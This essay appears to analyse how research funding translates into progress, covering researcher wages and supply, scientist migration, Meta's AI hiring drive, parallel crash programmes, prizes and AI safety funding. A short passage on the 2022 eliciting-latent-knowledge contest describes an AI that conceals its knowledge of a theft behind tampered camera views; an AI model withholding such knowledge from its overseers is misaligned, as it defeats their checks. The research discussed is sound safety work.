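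The effect on wages can be larger. Between 1980 and 1984, US federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy. Romer cites Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. At the higher wage, an 11% larger budget spent entirely on physicists would have bought only about 4.5% more of their work.

Other employers have to pay the higher wages too. A company with a fixed budget of $10 million for researchers can employ 50 at $200,000 each, but only 48 or 49 after a 3% rise. Government money can therefore crowd out private research even at firms with no connection to the government.

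How much of an increase goes into pay depends on how strongly the supply of researchers responds. If a 1% rise in pay brings in η% more researchers, then for small increases

share of the extra money that goes into pay = 1 / (1 + η)

If η is 0, all of the extra money goes to higher pay, and if η is 1, half of it does. In the example with the 3% wage rise, η is a little over 2.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, found a much weaker response. They used stock prices to estimate what American patents were worth, and counted how many inventors applied for patents in each field. When the average patent in a field became 1% more valuable, only 0.14% more inventors applied there. The response also weakened over time, from 0.17% in 1970–1995 to 0.07% in 1996–2019. If pay moved in line with patent values, an η of 0.14 would mean that 88% of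 any extra money went into higher pay. That figure is probably too high, because inventors' pay is likely to change less than the value of their patents.

Some of the money buys equipment, which manufacturers can usually supply faster than universities can supply scientists. But equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s, according to Romer.

### Why new researchers arrive slowly

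A doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree, so even students who respond to higher pay at once won't be qualified for years. Many don't respond at once, because they don't know what scientists earn. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none supplied figures on its graduates' salaries. Seven of ten business schools included such figures in their application packs.

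Universities are also slow to adjust. A university with a fixed number of professors in each department has little reason to let students crowd into science, and strict grading helps keep them out. At 21 selective American universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. The number of engineering degrees awarded to American undergraduates was no higher in 1995 than in 1981, even though personal computers had become widespread during that time.

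Immigration responded faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American science and engineering doctorates earned each year by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. A funder willing to hire from anywhere can therefore expand sooner than one that depends on a single country's schools.

Grants also train people. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, argue that when two proposals are equally good, a funder should choose the one from the younger scientist, who has more years left to use what she learns. This makes sense for a funder building a field over decades, but much less sense for one that needs results in three years.

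### Moving scientists to a new topic

Hiring existing scientists avoids the wait, but they usually want to stay in their own subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money it takes to get them to switch, using competitions in which the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

For each competition, Myers knew how much money was on offer, how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the topic, and who applied. He could use this to infer how much more money scientists want for making a bigger change to their work. Suppose they are as likely to enter a $2 million competition that would change their work by 10% as a $3 million one that would change it by 20%. Then the extra $1 million is roughly what they want for the additional 10 percentage points of change.

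Using this method, Myers estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) that a scientist would want about $4 million to change direction by 30%. That is more than twice the value of a standard NIH grant. Because it is also more than a typical competition offered, the estimate depends heavily on his statistical model. Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

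Myers also compared the winners with equally good applicants who missed out because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

The scientist would spend the $4 million on research rather than keep it. Myers also found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. At this price, moving 100 established scientists by 30% would cost $400 million, less than 1% of the $54 billion a year that AI donors might want to give. Each of the next thousand would probably cost more, because the people closest to the topic are the easiest to move. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its subject. Such a grant might be a cheap experiment for a funder trying to bring scientists into a new field.

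### When scientists do move

The arrival of a few outstanding scientists can substantially increase invention in a field. After 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and 26 dismissed chemists from Germany and Austria went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares 60 classes of chemical patents in which at least one émigré had an American patent with 106 in which only other German or Austrian chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' classes than in the others.

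The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with exile in mind. This raised the estimated increase to 71%. The researchers think the lower figure may understate the effect because antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, for looking too Jewish. But the estimated effect shrank noticeably when they allowed for the trend each class was already following.

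The émigrés' own patents account for hardly any of the increase. Thirteen of them had a total of 157 American patents from 1920 to 1970, while American inventors had nearly 1.4 million in the 166 classes. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive either. The increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the classes before. The 26 émigrés can't be credited with all of the increase, though, because younger refugee chemists were working in the same fields.

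The collapse of the Soviet Union had a less encouraging result. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States, which already had about 29,400 active mathematicians. The émigrés were exceptionally good, and between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared Americans in typically Soviet fields, such as integral equations, with Americans in fields such as statistics, where the Soviets had done little.

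Americans who competed with the émigrés published less than their earlier careers predicted. They were more likely to move to less prestigious universities or stop publishing, and they wrote fewer outstanding papers. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that they had greatly increased the total. The number of research jobs had hardly changed, and 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991. In later work, summarised in NBER's *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"* (2013), Borjas and Doran describe American mathematicians moving to other topics in response to the émigrés' arrival.

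Total papers may understate what mathematics gained, because journals had limited space and a better paper could only replace a worse one. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He made progress on it with a Soviet visitor, which would barely show up in a count of papers. Mathematics also had plenty of able people but too little money for jobs, the reverse of a donor's usual problem. A donor who pays for new posts as well as new people removes the shortage of jobs that seems to have caused most of the harm.

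### Meta's hiring drive

A rich employer can try to outbid everyone else for people already at the top of their field. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did this in 2025 after its Llama 4 models were poorly received. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal with the data company Scale AI that brought in its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the time that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A few of the people Meta hired left within weeks, including two who went back to OpenAI.

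The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, ten months after the deal. It scored 52 on a combined index of AI tests, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). On a test of advanced scientific reasoning, it scored 89.5%, against 92.7 to 94.3% for those three rivals (Fortune, 2026). An improved version in July still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI on a measure of coding (Fortune, 2026).

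In September, Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley (2026), *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). It released its next models in October, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model does many-step work for a user. Meta had fallen behind, but it was close to the front within a year and competing for the lead within about sixteen months.

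It is hard to say how much of this came from the hiring, because Meta also reorganised its laboratories and invested heavily in AI more generally, and nobody knows how good its models would have been with the old staff. Still, the case is strong evidence that money can buy a first-rate team quickly. It is weaker evidence that money speeds up a whole field, because researchers Meta hired from a rival stopped working for that rival.

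Hiring of this kind can even slow a field down. In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established company pays researchers more than a competitive market would, partly so that new companies can't afford them. Their data fit this explanation. In industries where established companies spent more on research, fewer new companies appeared and productivity grew more slowly, especially where researchers were scarce. The correlation could have other causes, and it doesn't show that Meta had such a motive.

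A charity that wants more work on AI safety can add a person to the field by hiring someone whose job was to make AI more powerful, even if the total number of AI researchers stays the same. Hiring someone from another safety group helps only to the extent that she is more useful in her new job.

### Hiring for AI alignment

Donors to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have been willing to fund more research than they could find people to do. One response is that they should have offered higher salaries. Banks and technology companies routinely attract clever people with high pay, so a charity could offer a leading mathematician $500,000 a year, or even $10 million. People in the field reply that some organisations did offer more than $500,000, though only to a few people. Academics in machine learning often refused, since they could already have earned that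 much in industry and had chosen not to.

The small number of suitable applicants is weak evidence about whether money can attract the right people, because some of the recruitment was off-putting. In 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, told would-be research fellows to attend one of its workshops before applying. It also recommended that they go to local meetings and publish ideas on a specialist forum. Someone with a good offer from a technology company had little reason to do all that unpaid for a small chance of a job.

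A more serious difficulty is that a buyer without expertise can't tell experts from people who merely sound like them. An invented example shows why higher pay doesn't solve this. Ten of 100 applicants can do useful research. A skilled judge accepts 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the others, while an unskilled judge accepts 60% and 50%. Raising the salary then doubles the number of able applicants and quadruples the number of others.

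| Judge and salary | Able people hired | Others hired | Able share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, old salary | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Unskilled, old salary | 6 | 45 | 12% |
| Skilled, higher salary | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| Unskilled, higher salary | 12 | 180 | 6% |

Higher pay brings in twice as many able people, but the unskilled judge now pays 16 salaries for each of them and cannot tell which 12 of the 192 researchers to listen to. A skilled judge at the old salary pays about three salaries for each able person. The result depends on whom the higher salary attracts. If it attracted able and unable people in equal proportion, the share of able people would not change.

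Meta's hiring problem was much easier than the one in alignment. Meta already employed experts, its recruits had helped build successful models, and tests would soon show whether their new ones worked. Alignment has fewer such tests, and even its experts disagree about what counts as progress. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people in the field, could not agree on whether one of Christiano's proposals was a promising route to safe AI.

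A buyer who hires an expert to do the judging still has to recognise the expert first. Even so, a buyer who knows little can do better than chance by asking several people who don't depend on each other, looking for achievements in a neighbouring field with clear results, or learning enough of the subject to notice bad arguments.

A specialist search firm can find people who would never have applied and persuade them to hear an offer. It might charge $50,000 to $100,000 per hire, which is little compared with the salaries under discussion. But a firm skilled at recruiting programmers may not be as good at judging alignment researchers.

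Paid trials give better information than interviews. Suppose the unskilled judge in the example gave all 51 people hired at the old salary a three-month trial, and a skilled reader then assessed their reports and kept 80% of the able people and 20% of the rest. About five able people and nine others would remain, raising the able share from 12% to 35%. The limit is the time of skilled readers, who are scarce for the same reason that experienced grantmakers are. If each report took two days to assess, 100 trials would take most of a working year. Checking a random fifth of them would cut that to 40 days and might discourage empty work, but it would miss the best report four times out of five.

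*Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes a far larger trial, mainly to change people's minds. It would pay the world's 1,000 most respected AI researchers $1 million each ($1 billion in total) to work on alignment for three months, and offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. Most would probably fail, and the hope is that they would then take the problem seriously. Critics expect that many would instead come back convinced they had solved it, because nobody had specified the problem well enough to prove them wrong. They suggest setting narrower problems, having judges stay in touch throughout, and starting with about 50 people, which would cost $50 million. Myers's results give some reason to doubt that three months is long enough to change what researchers do afterwards, and the smaller trial would test that too.

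Training takes longer but can add judges as well as researchers. Myers's findings suggest starting with people whose work is already close to alignment, since they need the least persuading. The effect may take years to show. Patenting by the émigré chemists' American co-inventors in the émigrés' fields increased mainly after 1940 and continued through the 1950s.

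## Do parallel projects and prizes bring results sooner?

A funder that has found good researchers can put them all on one project or set up several teams that try different approaches to the same problem. Using several teams can save a lot of time if progress depends on one insight, but much less if most of the remaining work has to happen in a fixed order.

### How much time extra teams save

Suppose a treatment needs one missing insight, and a single team would take ten years on average to find it. Suppose too that the team's chance of finding it next year stays the same however long it has already searched, which statisticians call an exponential waiting time. If N teams search independently, then

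average wait = 10 / N years

so ten teams need one year on average. They don't even cost more, because ten teams working for one year use as much labour as one team working for ten.

Further work, such as a clinical trial, usually follows the insight. If that takes three years, one team needs 13 years in total and ten teams need four, which is 3.25 times as fast. A hundred teams would need 3.1 years, so adding the last ninety saves less than a year.

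Ten teams speed up a search tenfold only if it depends heavily on luck. If every team needed exactly ten years, ten teams would finish no sooner than one. If a team were equally likely to finish at any time between five and fifteen years, the first of ten would finish after about 5.9 years on average, and together they would use almost six times as much labour as one team working alone. Extra teams therefore help more when somebody has to hit on the right idea than when a problem needs a steady build-up of data or skill.

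The teams also have to be independent. Suppose each of ten approaches has a 20% chance of working. If their chances are unrelated, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being right, and each approach has a 40% chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to just under 50%. Adding more teams that share the assumption can't raise it above 50%, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong. Splitting the ten teams equally between two unrelated assumptions of this kind raises the chance to 71%.

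### Running several approaches and dropping the losers

While at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson studied when to run projects in parallel. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the case for doing so is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

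Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. Building and flying a prototype of a new fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds some number of prototypes at once, then finishes one good design if it has any.

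| Prototypes built at once | Chance of no good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | 36% | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | 22% | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | 13% | $96 million | 44 months |
| 5 | 8% | $104 million | 42 months |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it often keeps the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Each additional prototype saves less time and costs more. If a month's delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

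Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, building a second prototype only if the first is unsatisfactory. Building up to three prototypes in turn lowers the expected cost to about $80 million but raises the expected time to 66 months. Building all three at once therefore costs about $10 million more and saves 19 months, which is worthwhile for a funder with a deadline but perhaps not for one without.

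RAND's researchers concluded that running more than three or four parallel attempts gained little, but that depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Scherer also studied a case more like early drug discovery, in which each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the experiments have to happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108. Planning up to 174 over two years and stopping early after a success is more profitable, though development then takes 1.4 years on average instead of one. Spreading the work over three or four years adds little more profit.

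All these calculations assume that researchers learn nothing from a failure that would help them choose the next attempt. If they do learn, working in sequence becomes more attractive. Parallel work becomes more attractive if a second success is also valuable. When the distribution of results has a heavy tail, so that a few are far better than the rest, the best result keeps improving noticeably as the number of attempts grows.

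### Adding people to one team

A funder can also add people to an existing team, but this often works less well. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, some tasks can't be divided, and a larger team spends more time keeping everyone informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of fifteen has 105.

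Suppose ten people have four months of work left, or 40 person-months, and their manager adds five more people. For the first two months, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up all the time of one experienced colleague, so the team completes only 10 person-months of work. Fifteen people then need two months for the other 30. The project takes four months, the same as without the newcomers, and any extra time spent on coordination makes it late. If the original ten had a year of work left, adding the five newcomers would shorten it to a little over nine months.

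Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and the example shows why it applies mainly to people added late in a project. Separate teams avoid most of the problem because they don't have to coordinate, but they may repeat each other's work.

### The Manhattan Project

The most famous parallel programme, the Manhattan Project, built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts its cost at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946 ($22 billion in 2008 prices), about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million.

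When the Manhattan Project began, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium atom and that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but they knew very little about how to build a bomb. In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the scientists how accurate the estimate was for the material needed for one bomb. They said it was correct within a factor of ten, and Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

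The project therefore paid for alternatives at almost every step. In May 1942, its leaders had five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, they took four into production. James Conant, one of the scientific leaders, warned that dropping some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse". The experts changed their ranking several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites for separating uranium in December 1941, but they proved unworkable at the time, and the project cancelled the planned plant eleven months later.

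Having alternatives saved the atomic bomb project in 1944. The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. But the first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, which ruled out a plutonium gun, and none of the uranium plants was producing rich enough material. A small group had been working on a second design, implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the bomb laboratory, reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The project also revived a discarded method of enriching uranium and linked the plants so that each fed slightly richer uranium to the next. The uranium gun bomb and the plutonium implosion bomb were both ready by the summer of 1945.

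The uranium methods succeeded only in combination. Lenfle argues that this differs from Nelson's picture, in which the funder compares competing designs and finishes one. A funder that shuts down every trailing project as soon as possible may therefore lose something it needs later, so it can be worth keeping a small team on a second-best approach.

### Operation Warp Speed

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, covers the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and backed six vaccines using three technologies. Much of the science already existed. Researchers knew from work on related viruses which protein to target, and *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* credits decades of research on mRNA, the genetic material in two of the vaccines, and on the fat particles that carry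 it into cells.

The programme saved time mostly by overlapping steps. Companies began large-scale manufacturing before trials ended, at the risk of having to discard the doses, and they combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. They still ran the small early safety studies. In December 2020, regulators authorised two vaccines with an efficacy of about 95%, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. No earlier vaccine against a new pathogen had taken less than four years, according to BioCentury.

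Backing six candidates helped, because one of them had not started its final trial by the end of January 2021, and a government that had backed only that one would have waited much longer. But Warp Speed was not responsible for all of the progress. Pfizer, which made one of the first two vaccines with the German company BioNTech, paid for its own development and received an advance order worth $1.95 billion.

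Money was less effective at speeding up production. The goal was 300 million doses, and companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. GAO found shortages of factories, trained staff and materials. Some supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks because manufacturers worldwide wanted them. Production was the hardest part of the work for the government to divide at short notice.

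### The War on Cancer

President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget grew from $432 million in 1973 to $815 million in 1977, or nearly 40% after inflation. The institute spread the money over many approaches, from basic biology to trials of new drugs, and about half of its 1976 budget went to basic research.

Much less was known about cancer in 1971 than about coronaviruses in 2020. Cazap (2013) recalls in *Changing the paradigm in the cancer war* that doctors had only a limited understanding of the disease and few drugs except cell poisons and some hormones. According to *The familiar dialectic between overclaiming and moral outrage over brain biology*, the new money led to a wave of premature trials that gave patients high doses of toxic drugs with little lasting benefit.

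Many researchers also shared the assumption that viruses cause human cancer, and the Act sped up their work, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In February 1975, The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* carried a headline that the institute was convinced it had isolated a human cancer virus. A leukaemia virus that American scientists reported that year turned out to be contamination with monkey viruses. A survey of cancer patients for another group of viruses also found nothing, according to *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by a participant in the virus programme.

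Viruses cause a minority of cancers, including most cervical cancer. Studying these viruses still taught biologists a great deal about the genes involved in cancer and helped to create modern genetic engineering. A funder interested only in a cure within ten years would have called the virus programme a failure, but one willing to wait thirty years might not have.

American death rates from cancer fell by 27% between 1971 and 2019, according to *The role of aging in cancer*. *The familiar dialectic* credits the steep decline after 2001 to the basic research that began in the 1970s. That probably gives the research too much credit, since fewer people were smoking and doctors were finding some cancers earlier. It is also hard to say how much of the research would have happened without the Act. The programme's supporters soon had to lower expectations. Benno Schmidt, who had helped to pass the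 Act, was asking for patience by 1977, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of more than €1 billion. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its first director, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a computer simulation of the human brain within ten years. More than a hundred institutions took part, but at first the project relied on one main idea, assembling a simulation from detailed data about brain cells and their connections.

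Neuroscientists had no agreed theory of how brain cells produce thought, and they had not mapped the connections in even a mouse's brain. In 2014, hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's aims and management and threatened a boycott. An independent review followed, Markram lost control of the project, and it turned to building shared databases and computing tools. It produced detailed brain atlases and useful software, but no simulation of a human brain. Unlike a bomb, which can be tested by detonating it, a simulated brain had no agreed test of success.

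### Why some crash programmes worked

The size of the budget doesn't explain the difference. Stine compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings with American research on energy technology since the oil crisis of the 1970s. The energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo ($98 billion in 2008 prices) or the Manhattan Project, but most observers consider it less successful. Its annual funding was a smaller share of the economy, though, so the efforts aren't fully comparable.

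Stine puts more weight on goals. The threat of a German bomb and the threat of Soviet dominance in space each led to one concrete task, with the government as the only customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a clean environment, and its products had to sell on the open market.

The bomb and the vaccines had two other advantages. Scientists already understood the basic principle, so most of the money went on finding out which of several plausible methods would work, and a test could show clearly whether a method worked. In the cancer and brain programmes, researchers were still looking for the principles. Four famous programmes can't establish a rule, especially since people tend to remember the most spectacular successes and failures. But the pattern fits the arithmetic. Parallel teams help most when at least one approach is likely to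 work and the funder can recognise it when it does.

### Paying for results

These programmes relied mostly on push funding, in which the funder chooses people and pays them in advance. Under pull funding, the funder names a result and pays whoever delivers it. Prizes and promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet both work this way. The funder doesn't have to judge which researchers are good, but it has to describe the result precisely enough for strangers to work on it.

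The Ansari X Prize, announced in 1996, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered and together spent more than $100 million. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004.

The prize money can't account for the ratio of ten to one that supporters of prizes like. If the 26 teams had equal chances, each could expect to win about $385,000, and the average team spent roughly ten times that. The teams must also have wanted fame, future business or a chance to go to space, and a prize for something less glamorous might attract far less spending. The win also didn't lead quickly to a useful service. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology and flew its first paying customers in 2023, nearly nineteen years after the win.

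Total spending also matters to anyone who cares about more than the donor's own budget. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate too much. A donor who draws scarce researchers into a race bears only part of the loss of the work they could have done elsewhere.

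DARPA, the American military's research agency, got quicker results with less money. In March 2004, it offered $1 million for a driverless car that could complete a 142-mile desert course. The best car covered a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second contest in October 2005, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. A car from Stanford University won in just under seven hours. This looks like very rapid progress, though some of it might have come anyway as sensors and software improved. The teams also had nineteen months to learn from their failures in the first contest. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's driverless car project. The company that grew out of that project did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020.

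Some prizes are never won. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $30 million in total for landing a private robot on the Moon and driving it 500 metres. It opened in 2007 and expired unclaimed in 2018, after several extensions. One team's lander reached the Moon a year later but crashed. The funder avoids most of the cost if nobody wins, which makes prizes attractive when nobody knows whether something is feasible. But a donor who needs a result within five years may lose that time waiting for a winner.

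### Promising to buy a vaccine

Purchase commitments suit products that people need in large quantities. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. They would top up the price of the first doses for poor countries if manufacturers agreed to keep supplying those countries at a low price. The later price was $2 to $3 a dose, compared with $50 to $100 in rich countries. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

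The first two vaccines were already in late development when the donors made their promise, so the money mainly affected production and delivery, which it seems to have sped up. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccines with a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. One comparison can't rule out other causes, such as differences in how easy the vaccines were to make.

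A commitment to buy a product is riskier for both sides when the product still requires a scientific discovery. The donors may describe the wrong product, and a company has to trust that they will still want to pay fifteen years later. The company also needs its own money to fund the research in the meantime, and a university laboratory that relies on grants usually has no such money.

### Prizes for AI safety

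The best-known prize contest in AI safety ran in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, asked for solutions to a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the picture may look fine even though the diamond is gone. The system may still contain information about the theft, and the contest asked how to train a system to report such information even when people can't check it.

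The centre offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising proposal. Its researchers judged each one by trying to think of a situation where the method would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, as 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody solved the problem. The organisers sorted many of the winning ideas into a few families and described a counterexample to each.

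For about $1,400 per entry, the centre saw how a large number of people reasoned about its central problem and made the problem known well beyond its own staff. That may be worth the money as a way to find talent, but the contest didn't produce a solution, which isn't surprising given that it lasted about two months. The judging would also be hard to scale up. A proposal was rejected once an expert thought of a counterexample, so the results depended on the skill of a few judges and could never show that a method was safe.

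Another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, had a much clearer test. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which the organisers could check by running the models. They awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each and none of the larger prizes. Researchers at Google later tried the eleven tasks on a bigger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. The objective test made entries easier to judge, but it didn't ensure that the results would remain important.

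### A question worth a billion dollars

Some donors have considered a far larger prize. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into the idea in a study that took one researcher about 16 hours. Rethink Priorities used the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous problems in mathematics, as its model and guessed that they had attracted about seven million hours of work in some twenty years. If an alignment prize attracted one fortieth of that, it would buy 175,000 hours, about 6% more than everybody had spent on AI safety until then. A $1 billion prize would then cost roughly $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted as much work would cost $570 an hour.

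These numbers are very rough, as the study notes, and they measure hours worked, not progress. They also depend on somebody winning. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the expected cost of the $1 billion prize would fall to $570 an hour, though the donor might pay nothing and learn little. The comparison with mathematics is probably too favourable, because solving a Millennium problem brings a mathematician great prestige. Salaries also secure full-time work, whereas most people may give a prize only a few spare evenings.

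Rethink Priorities saw the lack of a suitable question as the main obstacle to an alignment prize. The question would have to matter for the hardest parts of alignment, make sense to outsiders, and let everyone see whether an answer worked. It is easy to meet two of these conditions but not all three. One suggested prize was for explaining every part of an image-recognition network of a certain size, and another was for making image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without making it less accurate on ordinary ones. Both come fairly close to having a clear test, but somebody could win either prize without making a powerful AI system any safer. "Show that this system will never deceive us" is closer to what donors want, but no one knows how to check an answer.

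A badly chosen prize question could also do some harm, by sending talented people to work on something unimportant or rewarding them for making AI more capable. The study recommends using a question only if nearly all alignment researchers accept it, the intended entrants like it, and a strong sceptic has tried to find fault with it. One adviser preferred several $10 million prizes for different kinds of researchers to a single $100 million prize. That would also reduce the damage from any one bad question.

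The study quotes an estimate that at most five people were then comparing alignment research plans closely enough to find such questions. A donor could pay for that work before offering a prize. Ten researchers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.3% of a $1 billion prize.

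## What limits spending on AI safety research today?

Most of the money for AI safety comes as grants rather than prizes, and the amount has risen fast. Charities and private donors gave roughly $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals include policy work, training and computer security as well as technical research such as alignment, but exclude spending by AI companies and governments.

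| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | More than $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
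| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives Coefficient Giving's own figures, while most of the figures for other funders are outside estimates from mid-2026. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is twice what it had moved by June. The figures also count some money twice, because these funders sometimes give through one another.

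Coefficient's $1 billion is the total it promises in grants during the year, which researchers spend over a longer period. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If the average grant runs for two years, $1 billion in grants pays for about $500 million of work a year. Funding is still growing quickly. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, is slightly more than it gave to all technical safety research in 2025.

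The number of people has grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. Some of these counts are too high. In a comment on the analysis, an employee of a research centre listed with 25 staff guesses that only about a quarter of the centre's work belongs in the total.

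Over the same three years, Coefficient's technical grants grew about sixfold, from about $25 million (*New roles on my team*, a 2023 post by the team's head at the time) to $157 million (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). The number of researchers doubled, which gives an elasticity of headcount to funding of a little under 0.4. This comparison is crude because many of the researchers work for AI companies and never needed these grants, some of the 2025 money was still unspent, and part of it pays for computing. But it does suggest that headcount responds slowly to funding.

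### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient says it doesn't spend more because it lacks people to find and check projects. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, writes that its technical safety team had only three people investigating grants in a year when it gave away more than $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator. The final count for the year was over 200 grants, so each investigator would have handled more than one a week.

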